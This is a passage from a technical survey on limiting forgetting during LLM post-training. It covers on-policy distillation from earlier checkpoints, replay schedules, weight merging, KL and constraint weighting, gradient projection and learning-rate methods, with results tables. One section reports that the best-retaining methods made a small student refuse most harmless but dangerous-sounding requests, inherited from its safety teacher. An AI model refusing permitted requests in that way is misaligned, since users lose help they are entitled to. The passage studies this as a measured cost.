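| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.41 | −0.11 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.41 | −0.05 |

The signal averages −0.23 over the student's own samples. This average equals −KL(πθ ‖ π_T), so the method minimises reverse KL to the teacher, as SDFT does in theory. It works like a KL penalty included in the reward using the k1 estimator, except that the reference is a checkpoint chosen for the prompt and there is no other reward.

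The developer needs only the old prompts and the checkpoint, not correct answers or a reward model. The student also gets a signal for every token instead of one score for the whole answer. GLM-5's developers therefore sampled one answer per prompt in this stage, compared with 32 in their RL on reasoning.

One weakness, also visible in the table, is that the student samples A, the token it most needs to learn, only one time in ten. Zhang (2026) adds in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* that a negative signal makes a token less likely without indicating which token should replace it. Some implementations reduce both problems by comparing the two models' probabilities for several likely tokens at each position.

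### How developers used it in 2026

GLM-5 went through SFT and then three rounds of RL, on reasoning, on agentic tasks such as software engineering, and on general conversation. The team removed the KL penalty from the reasoning round to speed up learning. The last stage was distillation, with the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers. Each teacher scored answers to prompts from its own RL training set. *GLM-5* credits this stage with quickly recovering skills from SFT and from the reasoning and general rounds, but its description of the stage includes no before-and-after scores.

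*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA used distillation midway through training a 30-billion-parameter model. Some RL with checkable rewards had shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its mathematics. Training on instruction following could make its answers less appealing to people, and training on human preferences could weaken instruction following. The team therefore used three teachers. The original SFT checkpoint taught mathematics, a copy of it trained on human preferences taught chat, and a checkpoint from the latest RL stages taught instruction following and other tasks. After distillation, the model went through four more RL stages.

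The team compared distillation with RL on human preferences from the same starting point, using Arena-Hard:

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RL on human preferences | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RL on human preferences | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation matched the longer RL run on creative writing in a third as many steps, not counting the RL used to train the chat teacher. In mathematics, where the teacher already existed, distillation raised the score on the 2025 AIME from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, and GRPO raised it to 91.0 in 25 steps. The AIME has 30 problems, so the one-point gap between the methods is about a third of a problem.

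DeepSeek avoided the sequence of stages. According to Qiu, it replaced RL on a mixture of tasks with one joint stage for DeepSeek-V4, in which several specialist models taught a single student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the same approach in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialists. Qiu adds that an earlier checkpoint of the student taught the areas for which NVIDIA had no specialist.

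Joint training needs all the specialists at once, while sequential training can add abilities as they become available. Qiu notes that neither DeepSeek's report nor *GLM-5* compares the two approaches. One study that Qiu cites compares joint distillation with sequential RL, on a scale where 0 is the starting model's performance and 1 is that of a specialist in each subject. Joint distillation scored 0.937 and sequential RL scored 0.775, but the sequential RL had no recovery stage.

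### A small controlled case

*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, tests whether distillation can recover abilities lost in fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing assistant, on internal company documents, and Qiu reports that its IFEval score fell from 85 to 79. The team then distilled from the original assistant on prompts unrelated to the documents, which raised the score to 83.

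The model also kept what it had learned from the documents. According to notes by Yiran that reproduce the post's results table, it scored 18% on questions about them before training, 36% after training and 41% after distillation. The last rise is surprising, because the teacher had never seen the documents. Distillation may have made the model better at stating facts it already knew, though the rise could also be noise. Documents made up 70% of the training data in this run. When they made up all of it, the IFEval score fell to 45%, so most of the protection came from the data mixture rather than from distillation.

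Thinking Machines suggests alternating training on new data with distillation. This would let a developer keep a model's knowledge up to date without repeating the assistant training each time.

### Replay during training or recovery at the end

In November 2026, Qiu compared the main options using one small student, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The teachers were five publicly available specialist models that other developers had trained from the student model. The student learned logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following, in that order. Each stage had 20 or 21 training steps on the new subject.

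During each stage, the replay runs also included prompts from earlier subjects. The student answered them, and the checkpoint from the end of the previous stage scored the answers. The recovery runs had no replay during the stages but ended with a separate one, in which the teacher for each subject's prompts was the checkpoint saved just after the student had learned that subject. In joint training, all five specialists served as teachers at once.

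The table gives the average over 14 tests, the average on instruction following (which the model learned last), and the average with safety scored differently, as explained below. The student's overall average started at 35.72.

| Method | Steps | All tests | Newest subject | Balanced safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence alone | 104 | 42.87 | 36.34 | 45.84 |
| Replay, 7 steps per stage | 132 | 46.66 | 36.29 | 48.51 |
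| Replay, 3 steps per earlier subject | 138 | 48.12 | 35.76 | 47.64 |
| Replay, 7 steps per earlier subject | 174 | 48.95 | 35.10 | 47.53 |
| Recovery stage | 139 | 48.64 | 35.39 | 46.89 |
| Longer recovery stage | 174 | 48.35 | 34.71 | 46.23 |
| Replay, 7 steps per stage, then recovery | 167 | 49.14 | 35.28 | 47.20 |
| Joint training | 208 | 49.02 | 34.70 | 47.60 |

Replay with seven steps per earlier subject matched both recovery and joint training, since differences of less than about 0.46 in the overall average are within the noise of the tests. Replay and recovery were still level when Qiu repeated their runs. Replay did this well even though its teacher may already have forgotten part of an old subject, while each recovery teacher had only just learned its own. Replay also stores only one old model at a time.

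Spreading replay evenly mattered more than the number of steps. With seven replay steps per stage, the steps were split among more subjects at each new stage, and safety got only one in the last stage. Guaranteeing each earlier subject three steps raised the average by 1.45 points, although the total rose only from 28 to 34 steps. Qiu also tried matching the student's internal activations to the teacher's. This added about a point when replay was scarce and nothing when each subject had a fixed share.

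The fixed share requires a lot of replay in long sequences. With b steps per earlier subject in each stage, K stages need b · K(K − 1)/2 replay steps. At b = 7, that is 70 steps for five subjects but 735 for fifteen, compared with about 315 steps on new material. A recovery stage for fifteen subjects would take only 105 steps, but the developer would have to store fifteen checkpoints. Qiu suggests dividing a long sequence into segments that each end with a recovery stage, so that one consolidated model can teach everything from earlier segments. No one has tested this yet.

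Some of the apparent forgetting came from the answer format. After the mathematics stage, the student began putting its answers to MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, in a box instead of on the line that the scoring software reads. By the end of the code stage, the sequentially trained model appeared to have lost 7.4 points on this test. When Qiu scored the boxed answers, the same model had gained 2.0 points.

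### Costs to helpfulness

Both replay and recovery slightly weakened the newest ability, instruction following. Its score was 1.2 points lower with seven replay steps per earlier subject than with seven per stage, and recovery after plain sequential training lowered it by 1.0 point. In the recovery stage, the student starts from the same checkpoint that serves as the teacher for the newest subject. That teacher can restore the student to its starting level but not raise it higher, while the other four fifths of the steps train other subjects.

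The larger drawback was excessive refusal. Of the test requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, the student answered 89% before training and 95% after sequential training alone. With only seven replay steps per stage, it answered between 71% and 83%. With seven steps per earlier subject or with recovery, it answered between 13% and 27%, and the longer recovery stage gave the lowest figure. The safety specialist itself answered only 25%, so the methods that best preserved what the student had learned from it also preserved its excessive refusal.

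The ordinary average partly hides this problem because two of the three safety tests give credit only for refusals. The last column of the table gives equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and there the lightest replay did best of the methods listed. For a developer who wants a helpful assistant, the teacher's mistakes therefore matter as much as how well the student retains what it learned from the teacher.

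These results come from one small model and one order of subjects.

### Merging the specialists instead

Qiu also combined the specialists' weights without any training. A plain average of the five scored 45.07, below every replay method. TIES, which keeps only the largest 20% of each specialist's weight changes before combining them, scored 52.29, more than 3 points above the best trained model.

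That version needs all five specialists at the end. A developer can also apply TIES after each stage, keeping only the base model and the previous merge. The merged model scored 50.42, still above every trained model, but a safety classifier judged its answers safe on only 19.6% of a set of harmful prompts, compared with 91.1% for replay with seven steps per earlier subject.

The conditions were unusually favourable to merging. All five specialists came from the same model, and training had changed each one's weights by at most 0.5% overall. Distillation needs only the teacher's probabilities, so it also works when a specialist has a different architecture, if it uses the same vocabulary. Merging is still worth trying when the specialists share a recent ancestor, because it takes no training. The developer should then test safety separately instead of relying on the average.

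### When only the original model is left

A company that adapts an open model to one field often lacks the checkpoints and prompts from the model's earlier training stages. It has only the original model, its own specialised version and public prompts. *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests recovery under these conditions. The student starts as the specialised model. A frozen copy of the specialised model scores the student's answers to specialist prompts, and the original model scores the student's answers to general ones.

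| Model | Role-play: general tests | Role-play tests | Medicine: general tests | Medical tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.93 | 30.92 | 59.48 | 56.48 |
| Specialised by SFT | 41.11 | 41.08 | 49.97 | 60.96 |
| Ordinary distillation | 52.09 | 41.22 | 51.81 | 60.78 |
| Their method, UCMOPD | 54.43 | 45.00 | 55.88 | 60.95 |

Ordinary distillation recovered 69% of the lost general ability after role-play training but only 19% after medical training. UCMOPD recovered 84% and 62%.

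UCMOPD samples extra answers at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and keeps those whose positive signals are, on average, at least as strong as those in a normally sampled answer. Training then includes more tokens to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the student does.

The other change filters individual tokens by how plausible the teacher finds them:

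s = min( 1, π_T(yₜ) · e^H ),

where H is the entropy of the teacher's distribution. Training keeps an upward push with probability s and a downward push with probability 1 − s. Suppose the teacher gives four tokens 0.25 each, and the student gives one of them 0.4. The ordinary signal is −0.47, so training would make a perfectly good token less likely. Here e^H is 4 and s is 1, so UCMOPD never applies that push. It gives up an exact match to the teacher in return for leaving acceptable choices alone.

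In the role-play experiment, the extra sampling accounted for nearly all of UCMOPD's advantage over ordinary distillation on the general tests. The token filter alone raised the general average by only 0.08 points, though it raised the role-play average by 2.1.

The averages also obscure incomplete recovery in ordinary assistance. On Arena-Hard, the original model scored 51.2, the role-play model 7.0 and the recovered model 29.4. On IFEval, the score fell from 84.7 to 49.0 after medical training and rose to 71.5 after recovery. Recovery may be incomplete because public prompts cover too little of what the original developer taught.

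### Recovered and newly lost answers

Earlier checkpoints can also help within a single RL run. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool and saved 100 checkpoints over 500 steps. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 of the validation questions, but 4,553 questions were each solved by at least three checkpoints.

That gap probably overstates how much the model had forgotten. If a model has a 5% chance of getting a borderline question right at each checkpoint, and the chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least three of 100 checkpoints will get it right. The model may never have reliably solved many of the extra questions.

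The method starts from the best checkpoint and repeatedly picks as teacher the checkpoint that solves the most questions the student currently misses, so the teacher need not be strong overall. In a run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the checkpoint from step 490 was the most accurate, at 54.9%, and solved 57 of the student's remaining failures. The checkpoint from step 250 scored 52.8% but solved 78. Training uses only the student's wrong answers, and only on questions where the teacher succeeds more often than the student.

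The full method raised three models' average accuracy on seven search tests by 2.8, 7.4 and 2.6 points over GRPO. Most of the gain disappeared without the filter on questions and answers. On Natural Questions, for example, the smallest model scored 42.1% after GRPO, 45.4% with the full method and 42.7% without the filter. It scored 43.7% when the checkpoints were merged with a method related to TIES.

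On 2,000 validation questions, the 4-billion-parameter model recovered 60 that earlier checkpoints had solved but began to fail 45 that it had been getting right. The net gain of 15 could be due to chance, although the gains on the separate tests are larger. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that recovery is incomplete.

### When distillation collapses

Distillation can fail badly because it relies on the teacher to judge text that it might never write itself. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant to teach mathematics to a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers reached the length limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive.

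The training loss had fallen smoothly, with no sign of the collapse. Before training, the teacher already scored the student's overlong, repetitive answers higher than its better ones. This is probably because once a text has repeated itself several times, a language model gives each further repetition a high probability. Distillation then made those answers more common, much as RL exploits errors in a reward model.

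Leaving out answers that reached the length limit reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by 3.1 points. Starting with a round of SFT also helped, because the student then produced fewer bad answers for the teacher to reward.

In one successful pairing, other developers had trained the teacher by RL from the student's own starting weights, and the student's accuracy on competition problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. An earlier checkpoint is similarly close to its student, so collapse is probably less likely than with an unrelated teacher. It could still happen if later training has left the student writing text that the checkpoint evaluates poorly.

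Even in the successful runs, the student didn't learn to solve any problem that it could never solve before. When Cui and colleagues gave the original student up to 1,024 attempts and checked the solutions by hand, it solved every problem that the trained student could. Distillation had taught the student to solve often what it had previously solved only rarely. This suggests that distillation, like GRPO on the cryptarithms, can't restore an ability that the student never shows. To restore such an ability, the developer would need to train on answers written by the old checkpoint, at least until the student begins to produce its own.

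## Setting the balance between learning and retention

The developer has to choose a weight, λ, for each KL penalty, replay term or anchor. A value that worked in one project may be far too large or too small in another. For example, software that sums the KL penalty over the tokens of a 500-token answer produces a penalty 500 times as large as software that averages it.

### Sweeps, controllers and constraints

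The simplest way to set the weight is a sweep, in which the developer trains with several values, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and keeps the run that learns most within an acceptable amount of forgetting. Each value requires a full training run, and even a well-chosen weight doesn't determine how far the model moves. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 by RL to continue stories in a given style and to summarise text. Runs with the same KL penalty weight, β, but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the original model.

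For some experiments, they therefore chose the divergence and let software adjust β during training:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The limit cuts this to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At a measured divergence of 6.3 nats, the error is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5%. The limit prevents one noisy measurement from destabilizing training, but it makes the controller slow, since doubling β takes about 35 updates.

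A slow controller can react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with adaptive control in which the reward began to fall midway through training. The model had already moved far from the original, and the KL term had grown until it dominated the reward. A target in nats makes runs comparable, but it is no easier to justify than a value of β, because the developer can't predict from it which abilities will survive.

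A constraint lets the developer state the acceptable damage directly. The aim is to minimise L_target while keeping L_retain ≤ ε, where ε might be a small rise in the loss on pretraining text. Training still uses a weighted sum, but software updates the weight, now called a multiplier, after each step or group of steps:

λ_new = max( 0, λ + s · (L_retain − ε) ),

where s sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose a model has one adjustable number x, a target loss of (x − 1)² and a retention loss of x², and the developer sets ε = 0.04. With λ fixed at 1, training stops at x = 0.5, where the retention loss is 0.25. With s = 1, the first update raises λ to 1.21. It keeps rising towards 4, the value at which x is 0.2 and the retention loss is exactly 0.04. *SAMBAR* (2026), which uses a related method for models that control robots, makes the same contrast with a fixed penalty, which settles at a compromise.

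The multiplier can swing up and down as the retention loss crosses the limit. *BLADE* (2026) addresses this in unlearning, where the goal is to remove selected knowledge from a model and keep the rest. Its multiplier rises quickly when the retention loss is above the limit and falls much more slowly when the loss is within it. If the slow rate is a tenth of the fast one, exceeding the limit by 0.02 raises λ by 0.02 · s, and undershooting it by the same amount lowers λ by only 0.002 · s. *BLADE* also sets ε to a fraction of the model's average retention loss, so the developer doesn't have to choose it by hand.

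### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

Even a sweep over every possible λ can miss a useful model. Suppose training could produce three versions:

| Version | Target loss | Retention loss | Total at λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Neither A nor C beats B on both losses, so B is on the Pareto frontier, and it is the best choice for a developer who can accept a retention loss of 0.6. But B has a lower total than A only when λ is above 1.5, and a lower total than C only when λ is below 0.67, so no value of λ selects it. This happens because B lies above the straight line between A and C on a graph of the two losses.

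A multiplier alone doesn't solve this, because at any moment the objective is still a weighted sum. With ε = 0.6, the multiplier would rise while training favoured A and fall while training favoured C, so training would never settle on B. Methods such as *BLADE* add a squared penalty for exceeding the limit, which can help. With λ at zero and a penalty of 5 · (L_retain − 0.6)² above the limit, the totals are 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.0 for C, so training favours B.

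It is unclear how often this matters for language models. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) points out that the problem disappears if both losses are convex in the model's output probabilities, meaning that mixing two models' probabilities never gives a loss above the average of their losses. An equal mix of A and C would then have both losses at or below 0.5, lower than B's. Real networks can't represent every mixture, but the paper argues that modern ones are flexible enough to come close.

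The range of useful weights can be very narrow. In *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models*, Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied β while training an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME problems with GRPO. A slightly lower β made the model much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and a slightly higher one removed the gains in mathematics. They trace this sensitivity to a conflict between the gradients of the two losses.

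### Conflicting gradients and projection

The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, because a small step against either gradient raises the other loss. For example, a target gradient of (3, 1) and a retention gradient of (−1, 1) conflict because their dot product is 3 · (−1) + 1 · 1 = −2.

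Projection removes the harmful part of the target gradient:

g = g_target − ( g_target · g_retain / ‖g_retain‖² ) · g_retain.

Here it gives (3, 1) − (−2/2) · (−1, 1) = (2, 2). The dot product of (2, 2) and (−1, 1) is zero, so a small step no longer changes the retention loss. If the original gradients don't conflict, the method leaves the target gradient unchanged.

The table shows the approximate effect of one step at a learning rate of 0.1.

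| Gradient used | Direction | Change in target loss | Change in retention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | (3, 1) | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | (2.5, 1.5) | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Projection | (2, 2) | −0.8 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 2 | (1, 3) | −0.6 | −0.2 |

A weighted sum with λ = 1 would also give (2, 2). Projection therefore amounts to choosing a new λ at every step, which is zero when there is no conflict and otherwise just large enough to stop the retention loss from rising.

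Several versions of this idea predate its use in language models. *CORD* (2026) describes PCGrad, which projects each of two conflicting gradients away from the other, and A-GEM, which changes only the new task's gradient and estimates the old task's gradient from a batch of saved examples. *CORD* also changes only one gradient, but applies the method to agents that learn from RL and distillation together. It can protect either gradient, and in its main comparisons it protects the RL gradient.

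Projection can also work on separate parts of a network. Suppose the dot product of the gradients is −2 in one layer and +5 in another. The total is +3, so ordinary projection does nothing, even though the gradients conflict in the first layer. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) checks each module separately and changes the gradients only where they conflict, always giving retention priority.

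### What projection can and cannot prevent

Gradient conflict helps predict which facts a model will lose. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) trained language models on questions they had answered wrongly, then retested them on questions they had answered correctly. Among the correctly answered questions whose gradients conflicted with those of the training questions, the most strongly conflicting third accounted for most of the forgetting, and the least conflicting third for much less.

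A developer without old data has to estimate the retention gradient. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) does this with a distillation loss and proves that projection is the best update that leaves this loss unchanged. The paper calls this zero forgetting of the estimated pretraining distribution, but the guarantee covers only very small steps and only the abilities that the estimate represents.

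Steps of ordinary size can still increase the retention loss through curvature. In the example, projection moves both weights by −0.2, so the squared length of the step is 0.08. If the retention loss has a second derivative of 10 in that direction, the step raises the loss by ½ · 10 · 0.08 = 0.4, twice the increase that projection prevented. The problem is clearest with a KL penalty, because its gradient is zero at the start of training and there is no conflict to detect.

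*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) found that the curvature of the old task's loss accounts for most of the forgetting in its experiments, and that the loss's gradient contributes very little. Projection still helped, mainly by keeping updates out of the directions in which that loss curves most sharply. This is compatible with the result on individual facts, because once a model has finished learning a task, the gradients of separate examples can be large and still average to almost zero.

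Noise is another difficulty in RL, where each gradient comes from a small number of sampled answers. If the true gradients are unrelated, about half the batches will show a conflict by chance, and projection will discard useful signal. Qiang and colleagues found persistent conflict between the reward and KL gradients in the middle and deep feed-forward layers of their model. Their method keeps more of the conflicting part when the reward gradient is precise and less when it is noisy. They report smoother training and better reasoning scores than with ordinary GRPO.

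### Replay with gradient alignment

A developer can also train the model towards weights at which old and new gradients agree. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, combined replay with Reptile, a simple method for doing this. Every 500 batches, they kept only a tenth of the change in the weights:

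θ_new = θ_old + 0.1 · (θ − θ_old),

where θ_old holds the weights from 500 batches earlier. If a weight has moved from 1.00 to 1.50, it goes back to 1.05 and training continues from there. For small learning rates, Reptile approximately minimises the sum of the batches' losses minus a term proportional to the dot products of their gradients. Conflicting gradients therefore add to the quantity that training minimises. When the batches contain both old and new text, this should favour weights at which learning one does less harm to the other.

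The team trained models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. For two of these sizes, the table gives the average score on three tests of common sense and medical questions.

| Method | 560 million parameters | 6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reptile alone | 65.4 | – |
| 25% replay | 66.4 | – |
| 25% replay with Reptile | 67.5 | 76.8 |
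| 50% replay with Reptile | – | 77.1 |
| All languages together from the start | 67.3 | 72.6 |

The combination also gave the least forgetting at every model size when replay made up half of each batch. With a billion parameters, however, it did not substantially improve the average test score. Reptile added almost no computation. Replay at 25% increases the computation per new token by a third, which Abbes and colleagues found a better use of computing power than a larger model. Replay at 50% doubles the computation per new token, and they found that a larger model was then the better use.

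These results come from continued pretraining on far more text than an assistant's fine-tuning uses, so 25% may not be a suitable share for helpfulness training. They also don't establish that agreement between gradients caused the improvement, because Reptile is a form of weight averaging and limits how far the weights move whether or not the gradients agree.

### A learning rate that follows the loss

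The learning rate affects the balance even when the loss contains no retention term. Prashant and colleagues derive a limit on how much one training step can raise the loss on old data:

increase ≤ C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L,

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. The argument has three steps:

1. The old loss can't rise by more than the largest change in any old answer's log-probability.
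2. If the network's outputs respond smoothly to its weights, that change is at most proportional to the length of the update, apart from a smaller squared term. The length is η times the size of the gradient.
3. The gradient's size depends on the gap between the model's predictions and the training answers, and that gap is at most √(2L).

The limit is therefore highest when the loss is high, usually at the start of fine-tuning. FINCH, their method, compensates by setting

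η = min( η_base / √L̄ , η_max ),

where L̄ is a running average of recent losses. With η_base at 0.00001, a loss of 4 gives a rate of 0.000005 and a loss of 0.25 gives 0.00002.

Because the bound ignores the direction of updates, it has to cover the worst case, in which every update is in the direction that causes the most forgetting. Actual forgetting can be much lower. Prashant and colleagues use the bound to motivate the schedule and don't claim that the schedule is optimal.

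FINCH was tested on university chemistry, instructions in Galician and facts about invented authors. In the table, "other" is the average change on four general tests. The Galician score is how often a judge preferred the trained model's language to the original model's, adjusted for ties.

| Task and model | SFT: score | Other | Small fixed rate: score | Other | FINCH: score | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
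| Authors, Qwen3-4B | 83.5 | −9.6 | 65.8 | −1.5 | 83.3 | +0.1 |
| Authors, Llama-3-8B | 83.3 | −9.0 | 69.5 | −1.4 | 84.3 | −1.2 |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | −10.9 | 56.7 | +0.6 | 65.0 | −1.6 |
| Chemistry, Llama-3-8B | 55.8 | −9.6 | 51.7 | −0.1 | 56.7 | +1.7 |
| Galician, Qwen3-4B | 89.0 | −14.3 | 77.5 | −0.7 | 90.0 | −2.4 |
| Galician, Llama-3-8B | 97.0 | −8.5 | 94.0 | −1.8 | 98.5 | −0.5 |

FINCH learned about as much as SFT in every case. Prashant and colleagues report that it reduced forgetting by 93%, based on total drops across the six cases of 61.9 points for SFT and 3.9 for FINCH. Gains in some cases cancel losses in others in these totals, but the reduction is still 91% without this cancelling.

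By the same calculation, a small fixed learning rate reduced forgetting by 92%, so FINCH's advantage over it is that the model learned more. Part of this advantage may come from the short training runs, which lasted at most five passes over the data, because a model with a lower rate needs more steps to learn the same amount. The comparison with SFT also favours FINCH somewhat, since the team chose SFT's settings and checkpoints by performance on the new task alone, which Joshi and colleagues showed can exaggerate forgetting.

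Reducing the maximum size of the gradient did not have the same effect. When Qwen learned about the authors, lowering the maximum from 1 to 0.01 reduced the drop only from 9.6 to 8.3 points. A maximum of 0.0001 reduced it to 4.6, but the model then learned very little. AdamW, the training algorithm in these runs, probably undoes most of the reduction in gradient size because it rescales each update by the size of recent gradients.

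FINCH also preserved some kinds of reliability. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen's accuracy fell by 13.9 points after SFT on the authors and by 2.6 after FINCH. The model's stated confidence still matched its accuracy less closely after FINCH, though the decline was smaller than with SFT. Individual abilities could also suffer. For example, Qwen lost 5.1 points on MMLU after learning Galician.

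### Replay permits higher rates

To study the effect of the learning rate, Marek and colleagues pretrained models of 6 million parameters on English until they reached the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish to a fixed loss. Lower fine-tuning rates caused less forgetting, as did higher pretraining rates. But below a certain point, halving the fine-tuning rate doubled the number of steps and the model forgot just as much.

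Replay changed this trade-off, because when each batch also contained English text, the models could learn Spanish at a high learning rate, and so in much less time, without much forgetting. A developer with suitable replay data can therefore save training time by raising the learning rate, while FINCH is more useful to a developer who has only the new data. Nobody has tested replay and FINCH together, and these results come from very small models.

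### The limit that no weight can remove

Sometimes no setting of λ gives both learning and retention, because the model lacks the capacity for both. For example, a model might have a single weight w and output w for every question, when it should answer 1 to the old question and 0 to the new one. With squared errors, the weighted sum is w² + λ · (w − 1)², and training stops at w = λ / (1 + λ). At λ = 1 both answers are 0.5. At λ = 9 both are 0.9, so the old answer is nearly right and the new one badly wrong. Changing λ can't remove this conflict, but adding a second weight would, as in the first section.

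Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. By those estimates, a model with 6 million parameters could hold at most about 3 megabytes. They pretrained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens. To find out when capacity becomes the limit, they compared models of that size after different amounts of pretraining, and models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss. They fine-tuned all of them on Spanish with KL penalties of various strengths, until each model reached a target loss or completed 100 passes through the data.

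With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. A strong penalty reduced forgetting, but kept the small and heavily pretrained models from reaching the target. Larger models and those with less pretraining could reach the target while forgetting less. If retention were a constraint instead, the multiplier for a model that can't do both would settle at a value where the retention loss is at its limit and the Spanish loss is still above the target. The model could then learn more Spanish only if the limit were loosened.

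A model with poor results may still have spare capacity. In a second set of experiments, on general web text followed by mathematics, a KL penalty on pretraining text removed most of the forgetting at every model size, and had a much larger effect than size. A developer should therefore first check the replay data, the learning rate and the length of training. If none of these helps, the remaining options are to use a larger model, to use one with less pretraining for its size, or to choose which abilities to give up. Marek and colleagues mostly used models below 46 million parameters and inferred capacity from size and loss, so their results don't show at what point a current assistant would run out of capacity.

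### Mixing target data into pretraining

A developer who controls pretraining can prepare the model before fine-tuning begins. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages. They first pretrained the models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then taught them a particular ability using texts about music or examples of instructions and answers, and finally trained them on something else, such as chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed part or all of the second stage's data into pretraining, including it at most once.

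When the second stage ran until the model stopped improving, mixing music data into pretraining made almost no difference to its loss on music. But after the chemistry training, models that had seen more music data during pretraining had forgotten less of it. Testing only at the end of the second stage would not have shown this benefit.

These models had seen more music in total, so the team also compared models that saw each music text exactly once, either early or late. Moving more of the data into pretraining made the model worse at music right after the second stage but better after the third. Feng and colleagues conclude that a split between the extremes is best, because the late stage gives strong immediate performance and the early exposure makes it last.

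Mixing improved the trade-off in all four combinations of subjects at 135 million parameters, and the team saw a similar improvement at one billion. It also reduced forgetting of general web text, which matters most for a developer trying to add helpfulness without an alignment tax. Replaying 1% of web text during the second stage helped further, as did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In the larger model, replay mainly protected general text. *Mix Early, Forget Less* reports very similar experiments and puts the useful amount at a few per cent of the pretraining data.

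A simplified network suggests why a small amount of music data in pretraining can matter. Its output is a · b · x, where a and b are weights and x is a feature that appears only in music data. If both weights are zero, changing either one alone leaves the output at zero, so both gradients are zero and later music training can't start using the feature. The model can then learn music only by altering features it shares with other subjects, and chemistry training overwrites those. If pretraining has already made a and b non-zero, music training can use the separate feature, and chemistry training doesn't change a or b because x is zero on chemistry data.

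Real networks rarely start from exact zeros, so this explains a tendency but doesn't prove that early data are essential. Feng and colleagues measured losses rather than the quality of answers, and their final stage was always supervised. The method also can't help a company that starts from somebody else's pretrained model.

### Training a behaviour to survive later changes

RL can also prepare a model for later fine-tuning. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRPO, which trains a model to earn a high reward even after the worst change that later training might make. FRPO trains the policy πθ to raise the lowest reward among all policies Q whose average KL(Q ‖ πθ) is at most ρ.

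Searching through all these policies would be impossible, but the problem has a simpler equivalent. For a chosen level of caution τ, FRPO maximises

J = −τ · E_x[ ln E_y[ e^(−r(x, y)/τ) ] ] − β · KL(πθ ‖ π0),

where the averages are over prompts x and the model's answers y. When τ is very large, the first term is the ordinary average reward. A small τ gives much more weight to the worst answers.

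Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.7, and another earns 1 on 80% of its answers and 0 on the rest. GRPO ranks the second higher because its average reward is 0.8. At τ = 2, FRPO also ranks it higher, with a score of 0.76 against 0.70. At τ = 0.2, the second policy scores only 0.32, so FRPO ranks the consistent one higher. Later training can do more damage to a policy that already gives bad answers, because it only has to make those answers more common.

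The developer can estimate a suitable τ by dividing the standard deviation of the reward by √(2ρ). In safety training, the standard deviation was about 0.07, and ordinary fine-tuning moved models by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token. Using those distances as ρ gives a τ between 0.09 and 0.35, and the best τ in the experiments was 0.2. In mathematics, the reward varied much more, and the best τ was 2. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't support the theory exactly, because the theory defines ρ for whole answers rather than per token.

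For the mathematics test, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO or FRPO, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 coding examples. The scores after fine-tuning are averages of three runs.

| First stage | Mathematics before coding | After coding | Coding score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
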